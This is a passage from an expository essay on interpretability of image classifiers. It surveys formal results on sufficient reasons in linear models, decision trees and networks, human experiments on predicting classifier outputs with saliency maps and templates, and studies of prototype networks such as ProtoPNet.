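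"Easy" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For the other entries, computer scientists believe that no method can be fast in every case. They think Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and #P-complete problems are harder still.

Networks are worst or joint worst on every question, which fits the common belief. Neither linear models nor trees are better overall. Counting is hard for a linear model because its weights can combine in so many ways, but easy for a tree because a program can add up the counts from each branch. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is easy for a linear model but hard for a tree, and Barceló and colleagues prove that it is hard for ordinary decision trees too.

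Removing needless conditions from a path one at a time is quick, but it may stop at a set that isn't the smallest. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, give the example of a tree that recognises a type of orchid from four features: fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers, and a growth form called sympodial. For a plant with all four, "fragrant and sympodial" is a sufficient reason, and so is "one or two leaves, large flowers and sympodial". A program that removes "fragrant" first is left with the other three features and can't remove any more, although two would have been enough. To find the smallest set in a tree, a program may have to try a huge number of combinations, because the damage a pixel can do depends on which other pixels are fixed. Sorting works in a linear model because there is no such dependence.

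These are worst cases, and the problem can be much easier on real trees. Audemard and colleagues grew trees for 90 datasets and computed the smallest reasons with a general-purpose solver. The solver was usually fast, and the one-at-a-time method often found a smallest reason too.

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, extended the comparison from single images to whole models. A global sufficient reason is a set of inputs that determines the output for every image, so the model never needs the other inputs. Each model has only one minimal set of this kind, whereas a single image can have exponentially many minimal reasons of its own. This uniqueness helps with decision trees, where the smallest global reason is easy to find even though the smallest reason for a single image is hard to find. For linear models, the smallest reason for a single image is easy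 to find and the smallest global reason is hard.

A reader who sees a non-zero weight in a linear model of yes-or-no pixels may have no quick, reliable way to find out whether that pixel ever affects the output. Suppose four pixels have weights of 10, 10, 10 and 1, and the output is "yes" when the weights of the inked pixels add up to at least 15. Without the last pixel, the sum can only be 0, 10, 20 or 30, and adding 1 never moves any of these sums across 15, so the last pixel never matters. If the threshold is 21, the last pixel decides the output whenever exactly two of the others have ink. With hundreds of different weights, it can take an enormous search to check whether any combination of the other pixels brings the sum close enough to the threshold for one pixel to change the output.

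Barceló and colleagues present their work as a comparison between a formal measure and a common opinion. They don't claim to have defined interpretability, and they point out that most definitions refer to people. Their results concern the work a program has to do, and an answer that is easy for a program to find can still be useless to a person.

### How long the reasons are for handwritten digits

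Audemard and colleagues measured the length of sufficient reasons for trees over MNIST pixels. One set of trees told 4s from 9s and another told 3s from 8s. Each tree contained 250 to 270 pixel tests, and accuracy was about 95 to 96 percent. For the 4s and 9s, the median reason contained 22 pixel tests and the longest had 30. For the 3s and 8s, the median was 19 and the longest 28. The smallest possible reasons had the same medians, so a better search wouldn't shorten them much.

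Subercaseaux and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller for the view that an explanation with more than nine features is probably too large for people. An explanation with 19 pixels is well over that limit, although a person could take it in more easily as dots on the image than as a list of pixel numbers.

The number of different reasons is a greater problem. The median image of a 3 or 8 had about 15 million sufficient reasons, and one digit that Audemard and colleagues illustrate had 482,185,073,664. They show two reasons for that digit side by side, and both are correct even though they differ in many pixels. A person who sees only one might conclude that the tree relied on those particular pixels, when another set would also have been enough to determine the answer.

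Audemard and colleagues suggest summarising all the reasons together. A program can quickly find the tests that appear in every reason and the tests that appear in at least one. An image of a 3 or an 8 typically has eight of the first kind and about 94 of the second. The program can also colour each pixel by how many of the reasons include it. This summary is more faithful than a single reason, but it gives the reader a map of important pixels instead of a short argument.

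Questions about what would have changed the output have much shorter answers. For these trees, the median set of tests whose answers would have to change together contained two tests for the 4s and 9s and three for the 3s and 8s. A typical digit had about 60 such sets, and a program can list them all. Short sets are easy to understand, but they also mean that changing the answers to a few tests can change a tree's output from 3 to 8.

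Reasons for a neural network's classifications can be far longer. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) computed reasons for a network trained on MNIST digits and found that their average size ranged from 46.4 to 80.3 percent of the image's 784 pixels, or about 364 to 630 pixels.

A short reason isn't necessarily intelligible, either. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) describes a network that reads images of 16 by 16 pixels. For one image labelled 0, three white pixels are a sufficient reason, which means the network labels an image 0 whenever those three pixels are white, whatever the other 253 contain. Nobody would learn from this what a 0 looks like, but it is very useful for checking the network for faults.

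Part of the difficulty is that a reason must guarantee the same output "whatever the other pixels are", and nearly all ways of filling in those pixels look like static. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, note that critics find such strict reasons too large or uninformative, and that many researchers now ask only for a high probability that the output stays the same.

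This can make a reason much shorter. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a linear model with 1,000 yes-or-no features, all of them "yes" in the case they explain. The first feature has a weight of 1,000, each of the others has a weight of 1, and the threshold is 1,250. Any strict reason has to contain the first feature and 250 others. But if the other 999 features are each set to "yes" or "no" at random, about 500 of them will be "yes", twice the 250 required. So the first feature alone gives the same output with a probability of more than 0.999999.

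They also give a fast method for finding reasons close to the smallest possible size in linear models, if the user accepts a probability slightly different from the one requested. For trees the relaxed problem is harder than the strict one. According to *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022), no fast method can find even a reason from which nothing can be left out, unless a widely held belief about computation is false.

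The probability also depends on how the free pixels vary. Tossing a coin for each free pixel produces static, and a reason that holds for 99 percent of static may not hold for 99 percent of handwritten digits. A program could fill in the free pixels from real digits instead, but the reason would then describe the classifier together with a dataset, as the activation patterns for linear weights do.

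### Why interpretable models may still need explaining

Some researchers recommend transparent models, arguing that the model is its own explanation. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev reject this in the title of a 2023 article, *No silver bullet: interpretable ML models must be explained*, cited in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025). *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) argues that these models need explaining because paths in decision trees can include unnecessary tests and because interpretability has no accepted rigorous definition.

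*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) makes the same case for decision lists, in which a program works through a series of rules and uses the first one that applies. An explanation of an output from the third rule has to include both that rule and the inputs that stopped the first two from applying, which the third rule doesn't contain. The paper concludes that trees should be explained rather than used as explanations.

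Defenders of transparent models can accept most of this. If people need a program to extract a model's reasons, it helps if the program can do so quickly and with a proof. The results of Barceló and colleagues suggest that linear models and trees are better for this than neural networks. Audemard and colleagues take this view of trees, which they think can explain far more than their paths show.

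The argument that visible pixel classifiers need explaining is stronger than the argument that sufficient reasons can explain them. Nobody can take in 784 products or a tree with 250 questions, so a reader needs something shorter. A program can produce a sufficient reason, such as 19 pixel tests that guarantee the label 8, but the reader still has to work out how those pixels relate to the shape of an 8.

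## How well can people predict what an image classifier will say?

Experimenters usually measure forward prediction by showing people some images, asking what the classifier will output for each, and counting how many answers match. The count is hard to interpret because people can recognize what an image shows, such as a digit, and guess the output from that without understanding the classifier.

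Suppose a person reads 98 percent of handwritten digits correctly, a classifier gets 92 percent right, and their errors are independent. Both are then right on 0.98 × 0.92 of the images, or 90.2 percent. They also agree when they make the same mistake, but that adds only about 0.02 percentage points. So the person can predict about 90 percent of the outputs by reading the digits, without knowing anything about the classifier.

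The person's and the classifier's errors probably aren't independent, since a 4 that looks like a 9 can mislead both. If the classifier misclassifies every digit that the person misreads, they agree on 92 to 94 percent of the images, depending on how often they give the same wrong answer.

Knowing the classifier helps people predict its output only when that output differs from their own reading of the image, and a random sample contains few such images. A random sample of 20 test images would include 1.6 classifier errors on average, and about 19 percent of such samples would include none.

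A real insight into the classifier may not raise a person's prediction score. Suppose someone notices that the classifier tends to fail on slanted digits. Predicting an error on every slanted digit raises the score only if the classifier gets more than half of them wrong. Because the classifier is right 92 percent of the time, slant would have to be more than 11.5 times as common among the errors as among the correct outputs (0.92 / 0.08 = 11.5). The person would also have to guess which wrong digit the classifier will choose. Someone who learned that slant makes errors five times as likely would know something true about the classifier but should still ignore it when predicting.

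### People expect the classifier to agree with them

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) measured how far people rely on their own eyesight when predicting how a neural network will label photographs. Each question offered two labels, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and the network was wrong on two thirds of the images. Someone who always named what the photograph showed would have scored 33 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

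The 76 people who saw no explanations scored 49.8 percent, about the same as chance, but they predicted 85.3 percent of the network's correct outputs and only 32.5 percent of its errors. The more familiar the two categories were, the better people predicted the correct outputs and the worse they predicted the errors. Yang and colleagues call this belief projection, meaning that people assume the network will classify images as they would. The participants got no feedback, so they couldn't learn how often this assumption was wrong.

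Another 66 people saw example images and maps of the pixels that mattered to the network. They scored 55.0 percent. They predicted more of the errors (44.0 percent) but fewer of the correct outputs (78.9 percent).

The explanations raise the overall score only if the network is wrong on more than about 36 percent of the images. If the network had been right on 92 percent of them, and each group had kept its two rates, the group without explanations would have scored 81 percent and the group with explanations 76 percent. These figures are rough because the photographs were not a random sample, but they are a good reason to report the two rates separately.

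Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned belief projection into a formula for how people read a map of important pixels:

P(class | map, image) = p(map | class, image) × P(class | image) / total

The total is the same product summed over the two classes. P(class | image) is the probability the person assigns to an output before seeing the map. The other term depends on how closely the map resembles the one they would draw to justify that output. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that the classifier will call an image a 3 rather than an 8. The map would have to fit an 8 nine times as well as a 3 for them to think the two outputs equally likely.

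To test the formula, the researchers asked some participants to outline the parts of 89 photographs that mattered for each label, and others to predict a network's outputs. The formula's values correlated at 0.86 with the predictions of people who saw maps. If people read a linear classifier's template in the same way, they will compare it with their own idea of a 3. They would then mistake suppressor pixels, such as a dark patch that cancels the thickness of the pen, for part of the classifier's representation of the digit.

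Feedback may not improve people's predictions much. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked 149 people whether a classifier would label pictures as showing baseball, and told them its actual output after each one. They also asked people to label the pictures themselves, which measures the effect of eyesight directly. People who saw only the pictures labelled about 98 percent of them correctly.

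The classifier was right on 14 pictures in every block of 20, so people could have scored 14 by assuming it was always right. Over three blocks, the people who saw only the pictures averaged 12.0, 13.4 and 12.8. They lost points mostly by trying to foresee errors. In the last block, their wrong predictions of an error outnumbered their correct ones by about one on average.

In the second and third blocks, another group also saw the four images that the classifier's internal features placed closest to each picture. They averaged 13.9 correct predictions in the second block and 14.3 in the third, where they beat the simple rule by a third of a picture. The extra images also made their own labels less accurate, from 98.9 percent correct in the first block to 92.4 and 93.4 percent in the next two. An explanation can therefore bring people's predictions closer to a classifier's answers while making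 people worse at the task itself, and experimenters won't notice unless they also ask for people's own labels.

### Learning from maps and predicting without them

In all these three experiments, people who received an explanation could see it while making their predictions, so they might have read the answer off it without learning anything they could use on another image. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, addressed this by removing the explanations before the test.

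The researchers recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. Each person studied five images with a neural network's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images, and did this three times. Six groups also saw a map with each training image, and each group saw a different kind of map. A baseline group saw only the outputs. A control group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image without using the network, to test whether a map helps merely by making people pay more attention. During each test, participants could look back at the last five training images, so they didn't have to rely on memory.

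About 240 people took part in each of three tasks. In the first, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by relying on backgrounds such as snow or grass. In the second, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart by shape. The third used red foxes and kit foxes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, because the network often confused them. In the first and third tasks, the network was wrong on half the images, so someone who always named the correct animal would score 50 percent.

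The table shows the percentage of outputs that people predicted correctly in the three sessions, for the baseline, the control and three of the six kinds of map. Saliency maps show how much a small change in each pixel would affect the score. SmoothGrad averages these effects over noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM produces a coarser map from one of the network's later layers.

| What people saw in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
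|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (baseline) | 55.7, 66.2, 62.9 | 70.1, 76.8, 78.6 | 58.8, 62.2, 58.8 |
| Maps unrelated to the network (control) | 53.3, 61.0, 61.4 | 72.0, 78.0, 80.2 | 60.7, 59.2, 48.5 |
| Saliency maps | 53.9, 69.6, 73.3 | 83.2, 88.7, 82.4 | 61.7, 60.2, 58.2 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 68.7, 75.3, 78.0 | 83.0, 85.7, 86.3 | 50.3, 55.0, 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM maps | 77.6, 85.7, 84.1 | 81.9, 83.5, 82.4 | 54.4, 52.5, 54.1 |

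Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a method that covers up parts of the image did significantly better than the baseline on huskies and wolves. Three methods, including Saliency and SmoothGrad, did so on leaves, and none did on foxes. A few of the fox scores are slightly above the baseline, but each comes from about 30 people answering seven questions, so a gap of a few points could easily be chance.

Colin and colleagues summarise how useful a kind of map is with a ratio:

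Utility-K = (share of outputs predicted after K training images with maps) / (share predicted after K training images without maps)

For Grad-CAM with huskies and wolves, the ratio is 77.6 / 55.7 = 1.39 in the first session, then 1.29 and 1.34 in the next two. The overall utility is the area under the curve of these ratios, here 1.34, the same as their average. Ratios from different tasks are hard to compare because a higher baseline lowers the highest possible ratio. In the last session with leaves, predicting every output correctly would give only 100 / 78.6 = 1.27, compared with 1.59 for huskies and wolves.

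The scores for leaves are also hard to interpret. The baseline group, which saw only examples, correctly predicted 78.6 percent of the network's outputs by the end. They started without knowing the two plant families, but they may have learned some botany by using the outputs as labels. That would let them predict the outputs of any accurate leaf classifier without knowing what was peculiar to this one. The husky task is better evidence that people learned about the network, because they had to set aside what they knew about the animals.

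Colin and colleagues looked for reasons why the maps failed with foxes. The failure wasn't explained by how accurately a method identified the pixels that drove the output. They favor the explanation that a map shows which parts of an image affected the output, but not which features of those parts mattered. If the map highlights an ear, a person still can't tell whether the network responded to its shape or its width. Consistent with this, maps helped less when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked alike. In a later doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), Fel likewise concludes that such maps are enough to expose biases in simple settings but are ineffective in complex ones. The template of a linear classifier is more specific than these maps, because the sign of each weight shows whether ink at that pixel raises or lowers the score. Colin and colleagues' explanation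 therefore gives no reason to expect templates to fail.

Colin and colleagues discuss full visibility only in theory. They say that an explanation could be entirely faithful by giving people all the classifier's parameters, but that this would "obviously be too complex to be understood by a user". They didn't test this claim, since none of their groups received the parameters. It is a safe claim for the networks they used, which have millions of parameters, but less so for a small linear classifier. They introduce their approach with a linear classifier, as the usual example of a model that people can learn to predict because its workings are intuitive, though they didn't test that either.

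Almost the same experiment could have tested both claims. For a linear classifier that distinguishes two digits, a saliency map shows the size of each pixel's weight and is the same for every image. Adding the bias and the signs of the weights would make the map a complete description of the model.

### Language models in place of people

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so some researchers give the training examples and explanations to a language model and ask it to predict the classifier's outputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* examines this practice on text classification tasks, such as sorting short biographies by occupation and film reviews by sentiment. Half of the classifier outputs in the tests were correct and half were incorrect, so a language model that always gave the correct label would score 50 percent.

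On several datasets, the simulators scored above 70 percent when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes. Even if a simulator matches all of the classifier's correct outputs, it must also match at least 40 percent of the errors to reach 70 percent, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The simulators had not seen any of the classifier's outputs, so the same texts presumably misled both.

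Adding explanations made little difference. In a test with the classes dentist, physician and surgeon, one method counted words such as "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against dentist, while another associated the class with "teeth" and "D.D.S.", but the average scores were the same. When simulators were explicitly told to imitate the classifier, their scores generally fell. Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where simulators did less well on their own.

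An earlier study tried to prevent this by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0". *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tests this remedy with a deliberately useless explanation, the name of the class, which scored higher than every other explanation of its type. The word "surgeon" doesn't explain how a classifier recognises surgeons, but it reveals what "Class_0" means, so the simulator can do the task itself.

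These experiments used fairly small language models without step-by-step reasoning, and one of the four models did not follow the general pattern. Larger models, or people, might make better use of explanations. But both problems could also arise when people predict the outputs of image classifiers.

People who know nothing about a classifier can still score above 50 percent, even when half the outputs shown are correct, if they misread the same digits it does. An experiment therefore needs a group that receives no information about the classifier. The baseline group in the husky experiment doesn't quite qualify, because it saw the network's outputs during training.

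Hiding the class names may not stop people from answering by reading the digits, because templates are often legible. Suppose an experimenter calls the digits "Class A" and "Class B" and shows people the template for each. They recognise a 3 and an 8, work out which label is which, and then read the digit in each test image. Taking the templates away before the test doesn't help, since people will remember that A means 3. They could have learned the same thing from a printed 3, so the experimenter has to compare them with a group shown printed digits to find out whether the weights contribute anything more.

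Another option is to use unfamiliar symbols. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) compares MNIST digits with matching digits in Kannada, an Indian script that the participants couldn't read, and asks people to judge whether a network has classified them correctly. Participants don't know the names of the Kannada digits, but they can still see the shapes and may learn to match them after a few examples, as they could with the leaves.

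### Images on which classifiers disagree

An experimenter can also choose images for which eyesight is a poor guide to a classifier's answer. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) made 1,008 such images for *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They adjusted the inputs to a program that generates pictures of objects until two of four ImageNet classifiers confidently gave the same picture different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". All four classifiers had been trained to withstand small deliberate changes to an image. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image. They gave their own opinion of the image and didn't try to predict a classifier's answer, so the results show how well eyesight alone would have predicted it.

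On images made so that two networks gave opposite answers, people's choices would have predicted a network's answer no better than a coin toss. They matched each of the four networks between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the time. The average across the four had to be 50 percent, because a person could agree with only one of the two networks on each image. No network matched people far more often than the others, although one could have.

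A participant's answer matched the majority choice of the other nine people 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time, so the participants weren't guessing. But even when all ten agreed on an image, their answer matched the networks' only 45.3 to 54.5 percent of the time.

People's judgments were a better guide to networks that hadn't been used to make the images. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 of these networks, which on average agreed with individual participants 67.3 percent of the time. Pairs of participants agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. So people and these networks differ somewhat in how they sort unusual images in general, and a larger difference appears only when someone searches for a particular network's peculiarities.

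In the example at the start of this section, a person who names the digit they see correctly predicts about 90 percent of the outputs for ordinary digits, but only about half for images made so that two networks disagree. The gap can be even wider for linear pixel classifiers. For the one that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked, naming the digit nearly always predicted the output on the original images and almost never did on the altered ones. Accuracy at forward prediction is therefore meaningless without a description of how the experimenter chose the images.

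*Controversial stimuli* (2019) used digits for some of the earliest images made to divide classifiers. It includes linear classifiers that tell 3s from 7s using features from a network trained on photographs. On the divisive images, people agreed more with a generative model, which learns what each digit looks like, than with the linear classifiers. This result may not hold for pixel templates, because the linear classifiers used the network's features instead of raw pixels. Reznik and colleagues add that when two robust networks disagreed in this earlier work, the images often looked like nothing at all.

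Unrecognisable images might still be useful for testing whether people can use a template. If an image has only one dark spot, there is no digit to recognise, but a person with the templates for 3 and 8 can see which has the higher weight at that spot, and only needs to allow for the biases. With ten spots they have to estimate a sum, and a real digit may have over a hundred inked pixels. An experimenter could add spots gradually to find out when people can no longer use the weights.

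### The missing experiment

A search found no experiment that measured how well people could predict a linear pixel classifier's outputs on new images after seeing all its weights. The search was too brief to show that none exists, and it did not cover decision trees over pixels.

The closest study found was *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), in which 349 people looked at a neural network's classifications of MNIST digits. The explanations were the three most similar training images, so participants never saw the network's weights. The network was right about 99 percent of the time, so the researchers had to collect its errors from several runs. A simpler classifier would make enough errors on its own. The one Goodfellow and colleagues trained was wrong on 1.6 percent of 3s and 7s, which would be about 30 errors among the roughly 2,000 MNIST test images of those digits.

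The apartment price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people every weight, and eight weights made them worse at predicting the model's output. Participants read those weights as numbers. A template's 784 weights need not make prediction even harder, because they form a picture, and people can take in a picture much faster than a column of figures.

A suitable experiment could compare five groups, all predicting the same linear classifier for the same pair of digits:

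| Group | Information before the test | What the comparison with the previous group measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The names of the digits | (starting point: eyesight and shared mistakes) |
| 2 | The classifier's outputs for 20 images | Learning from its behaviour |
| 3 | The same outputs and two printed digits | Extra attention, or help from seeing a typical digit |
| 4 | The same outputs and another linear classifier's template | Learning what linear classifiers are like in general |
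| 5 | The same outputs, the right template and the bias | Learning from this classifier's own weights |

The last comparison tests whether seeing this classifier helps. Group 4's template should come from a classifier that is about as accurate but makes different mistakes, for example because its designer used a different penalty on large weights. If groups 4 and 5 did equally well, and both did better than group 3, people would have learned something about linear classifiers but nothing specific to the one they were predicting. The experimenter would also have to explain to groups 4 and 5 how a template works.

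The two classifiers also make it possible to control for people's ability to read the digits themselves. Suppose the test uses only images on which the classifiers disagree, and half the people predict one classifier while the other half predict the other. People who just name the digit they see would give the same answer whichever classifier they were assigned, and that answer would be right for exactly one of the two. Naming the digit therefore averages 50 percent accuracy across the two halves, even when people and classifiers tend to misread the same digits.

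Existing studies suggest some practical details. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), which tests predictions about time series, people answer 20 practice questions with feedback and then 20 without. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants earned a bonus of £0.50 for each correct prediction, to keep them motivated. People in its pilot studies became very confused when the class kept changing, which is a reason to use only one pair of digits. If individual scores typically differed from their group's average by ten percentage points, the difference between two groups of 100 people would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is small enough to detect a gain of five points.

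The template could stay on the screen during the test because it is the same for every image, whereas a map for a particular image might reveal the classifier's output for that image. A time limit would keep people from doing the arithmetic. If each product takes ten seconds, someone with 30 seconds could work out only three of the 784, so they would have to judge by eye how well the ink fits the template.

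A decision tree needs a different test, because a person who can see it may be able to run it by hand. In 30 seconds they could answer three questions, which is enough to reach a leaf in a very small tree. The experimenter would therefore have to remove the tree before the test and measure what people remembered from studying it. They would probably remember the first few questions better than the hundreds below them, so a fair comparison group would see only those first questions and the digit the tree outputs most often after each combination of answers. If that group predicted the tree's outputs just as well, seeing the rest of the tree would not have improved people's predictions.

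## Are parts, prototypes and concepts easier to follow than pixels?

People may struggle with pixel classifiers because of the pixels rather than the weights or splits. If so, a classifier built from larger or more familiar pieces should be easier to follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, urges designers to build models that people can understand instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. But she doesn't recommend classifying photographs with linear classifiers or decision trees that take pixels as input.

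Rudin thinks that interpretability has no general definition, because what helps people depends on the subject. She says designers usually restrict a model's form so that it is useful to someone or fits known facts, for example by never letting a predicted risk fall when a certain risk factor rises. For tables of data such as ages and past arrests, she favours sparse models, since people can handle only about seven things at once. She rejects this measure for images, writing that "sparsity in pixel space does not make sense."

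She gives little argument for the remark, but Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) give one in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. They argue that each column in a table is a meaningful predictor by itself, while a single pixel is not, and they ask whether anyone would find a classifier of natural images interpretable if it used only a few pixels. The network described earlier labels an image 0 whenever three particular pixels are white. That example suggests that people would not find such a classifier interpretable, even though anyone could memorise the rule.

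Their general definition says that an interpretable model obeys constraints, specific to its domain, that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. In a typical case, training minimises

average loss on the training data + C × interpretability penalty

where C sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for a lower penalty. The penalty has to be something a computer can calculate, such as the number of leaves in a tree, so a low penalty shows that people understand the model better only if the designer chose the right quantity. Rudin and colleagues accept that the resulting model may not be interpretable enough to use, and that designers may have to revise the definition several times with experts in the subject.

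Rudin notes that experts explain their judgments about images to each other by pointing to parts of the picture and saying why those parts matter. She wants networks to reason about parts in the same way, as a step in the calculation. Maps of important pixels don't do this. In her example, a photograph of a husky, the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

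### Comparing patches with stored patches

The network she has in mind is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, trained to recognise 200 species of bird. A deep network first turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, each with a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. ProtoPNet then compares all 49 lists with a set of stored lists called prototypes, ten for each species. Each comparison produces a similarity score:

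similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here d is the distance between the two lists, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 0.02 gives a similarity of about 3.9, and one of 0.31 gives about 1.4. For each prototype, the program keeps only the similarity at the best-matching position. The score for a species is a weighted sum of these similarities.

During training, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest list of numbers from a training photograph of the same species, so it can show the prototype as a patch of that photograph. In an example with a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head matches a stored woodpecker head with a similarity of 6.499, and its wing matches a stored wing with a similarity of 4.392. A reader can see all four patches, the similarities and the weights.

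In ProtoPNet's last step, the score for one species is roughly a sum of ten products, because training pushes the weights that connect a prototype to other species towards zero. A person with a calculator, taking ten seconds per product, could work out that score in under two minutes. A linear classifier over the same colour photographs would need 150,528 products for one species, which would take more than 17 days without a break. Computing the scores for all 200 species from ProtoPNet's similarities would take 2,000 products, or about five and a half hours.

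This step is also decomposable in Lipton's sense, at least on the surface, because each input comes with a picture and each weight has a clear role. It also has some algorithmic transparency, because once the rest of the network is fixed, finding the last layer's weights is a convex problem, as it is for logistic regression.

However, the reader can't calculate the score of 6.499 from the two pictures of heads. It comes from a deep network with too many parameters to follow, so ProtoPNet is not transparent at the pixel level. The decision tree on hand-made measurements had a similar weakness, but a person could at least check a digit's width with a ruler.

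Rudin says that ProtoPNet's explanations are the model's actual computations. This is true of the similarities and the weighted sum, but less true of the pictures. To show a prototype, the program enlarges the 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the top 5 percent of values. Each position in the grid corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but in a deep network the numbers at that position can also depend on pixels well outside the square. The box shows roughly where the match is, and the reader has to guess what the network matched.

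Chen and colleagues offer some evidence that it is usually easy to guess what a prototype represents, though they judged the examples themselves. They looked up the image patches closest to several prototypes. Each prototype's patches nearly always showed the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses or the yellow stripes on golden-winged warblers' wings. Prototypes whose nearest patches came from several species usually showed background, and the program could remove these prototypes automatically.

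Rudin and colleagues distinguish fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation people can understand, from partly interpretable ones. They generally prefer fully interpretable models for tables of data. For natural images, they recommend networks that give people a visual understanding of the intermediate steps, but they don't claim that such networks are transparent throughout.

### Do people see the same similarities?

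A prototype explains a prediction only if people agree that it looks like the image patch it was matched to. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work by Hoffmann and colleagues, who found that ProtoPNet's similarity does not correspond to similarity in meaning and that someone could exploit the mismatch. Kim and colleagues then ran 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited online. Most studies used photographs of birds and hid the species names, so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

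They compared four methods. Grad-CAM maps the important regions of an image for an ordinary network after training. BagNet collects evidence for each class from small regions of the image, adds it up and outputs the class with the highest total. ProtoPNet works as described above, and ProtoTree is a decision tree that checks at each branch whether a prototype is present in the image.

In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. The last column of the table covers only photographs that the model classified correctly.

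| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct species picked out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

ProtoPNet did best at helping people doubt wrong predictions, but they still believed more than half of them. Suppose the network is right on 80 percent of photographs, roughly as in Chen and colleagues' tests. With the rates in the table, about 85 percent of the predictions people believed would be right, but so would about 70 percent of those they rejected. The explanations would help people spot some errors, but not well enough to justify overruling the network.

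In the second task, maps added to an ordinary network gave the best results, ahead of both prototype models. The comparison isn't quite even, because Kim and colleagues had to simplify each method in a different way. ProtoTree had 511 questions, with up to ten on a path, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies. So in the main study, participants saw the tree's earlier decisions and answered only the last two questions.

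Participants agreed with the tree on both questions only 33.8 percent of the time. If they were equally likely to agree on each question, they agreed on about 58 percent of single questions, when guessing would give 50 percent. At that rate, someone who answered all ten questions on a full path would reach the tree's leaf less than 1 percent of the time. Yet participants correctly answered 86.5 percent of the questions about a simple example tree, so the structure of a decision tree wasn't the problem.

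Simulating a classifier by hand can get harder when parts replace pixels. Anyone can check whether pixel 406 exceeds 100, even if they see no reason to. Checking whether an image contains a certain prototype seems more sensible, but the answer depends on a distance between lists of numbers that people can't see. Participants' ratings of how similar the patches looked had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores.

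The evidence about ProtoPNet's scores is weaker. Kim and colleagues compared rankings and found correlations of −0.25 and −0.52, where a negative value would mean agreement. Neither was statistically significant (p = 0.49 and p = 0.12). These p-values correspond to samples of about ten, which could easily miss a moderate relationship, so the result doesn't show that people and ProtoPNet disagree about what looks alike.

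BagNet outputs the class whose map has the highest total, so people could predict its output by judging which of four maps contained the most evidence. They picked the right map 50.4 percent of the time when BagNet had classified the bird correctly and 30.0 percent when it had not. Using a linear classifier's template without doing the arithmetic also requires estimating a total by eye. But the four maps were for BagNet's leading candidates, so their totals were probably close. Judging a clear 3 against templates for 3 and 8 might be easier.

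*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises *HIVE* for asking people to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, on which opinions differ greatly. Random differences of this kind would pull a correlation towards zero, so the figure of 0.06 may exaggerate the disagreement about similarity, but they can't explain why people chose the wrong species. The paper also objects that *HIVE* sorts the prototypes by class and hides the similarity scores, which is not how such models classify an image. If people could see the scores, they could add them up to find the output, but they would be simulating only the last step and would still have to take the scores on trust.

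Kim and colleagues say they tried to present every method as favourably as possible, and that they left out most of ProtoPNet's technical details because of their pilot studies. They acknowledge that 50 people per study is few, and that an ideal evaluation would involve subject experts or people who use such a model in practice. A search found no human studies of these models from 2025 or 2026, so newer prototype networks may do better or worse than these results suggest.

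A picture of a woodpecker's head doesn't show whether the head's colour or its shape matters to the match. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) presents one remedy, a method that explains the prototypes after ProtoPNet has learned them. This may well help readers, but ProtoPNet's designers wanted to make such post-hoc explanations unnecessary.

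### Naming what the network sees

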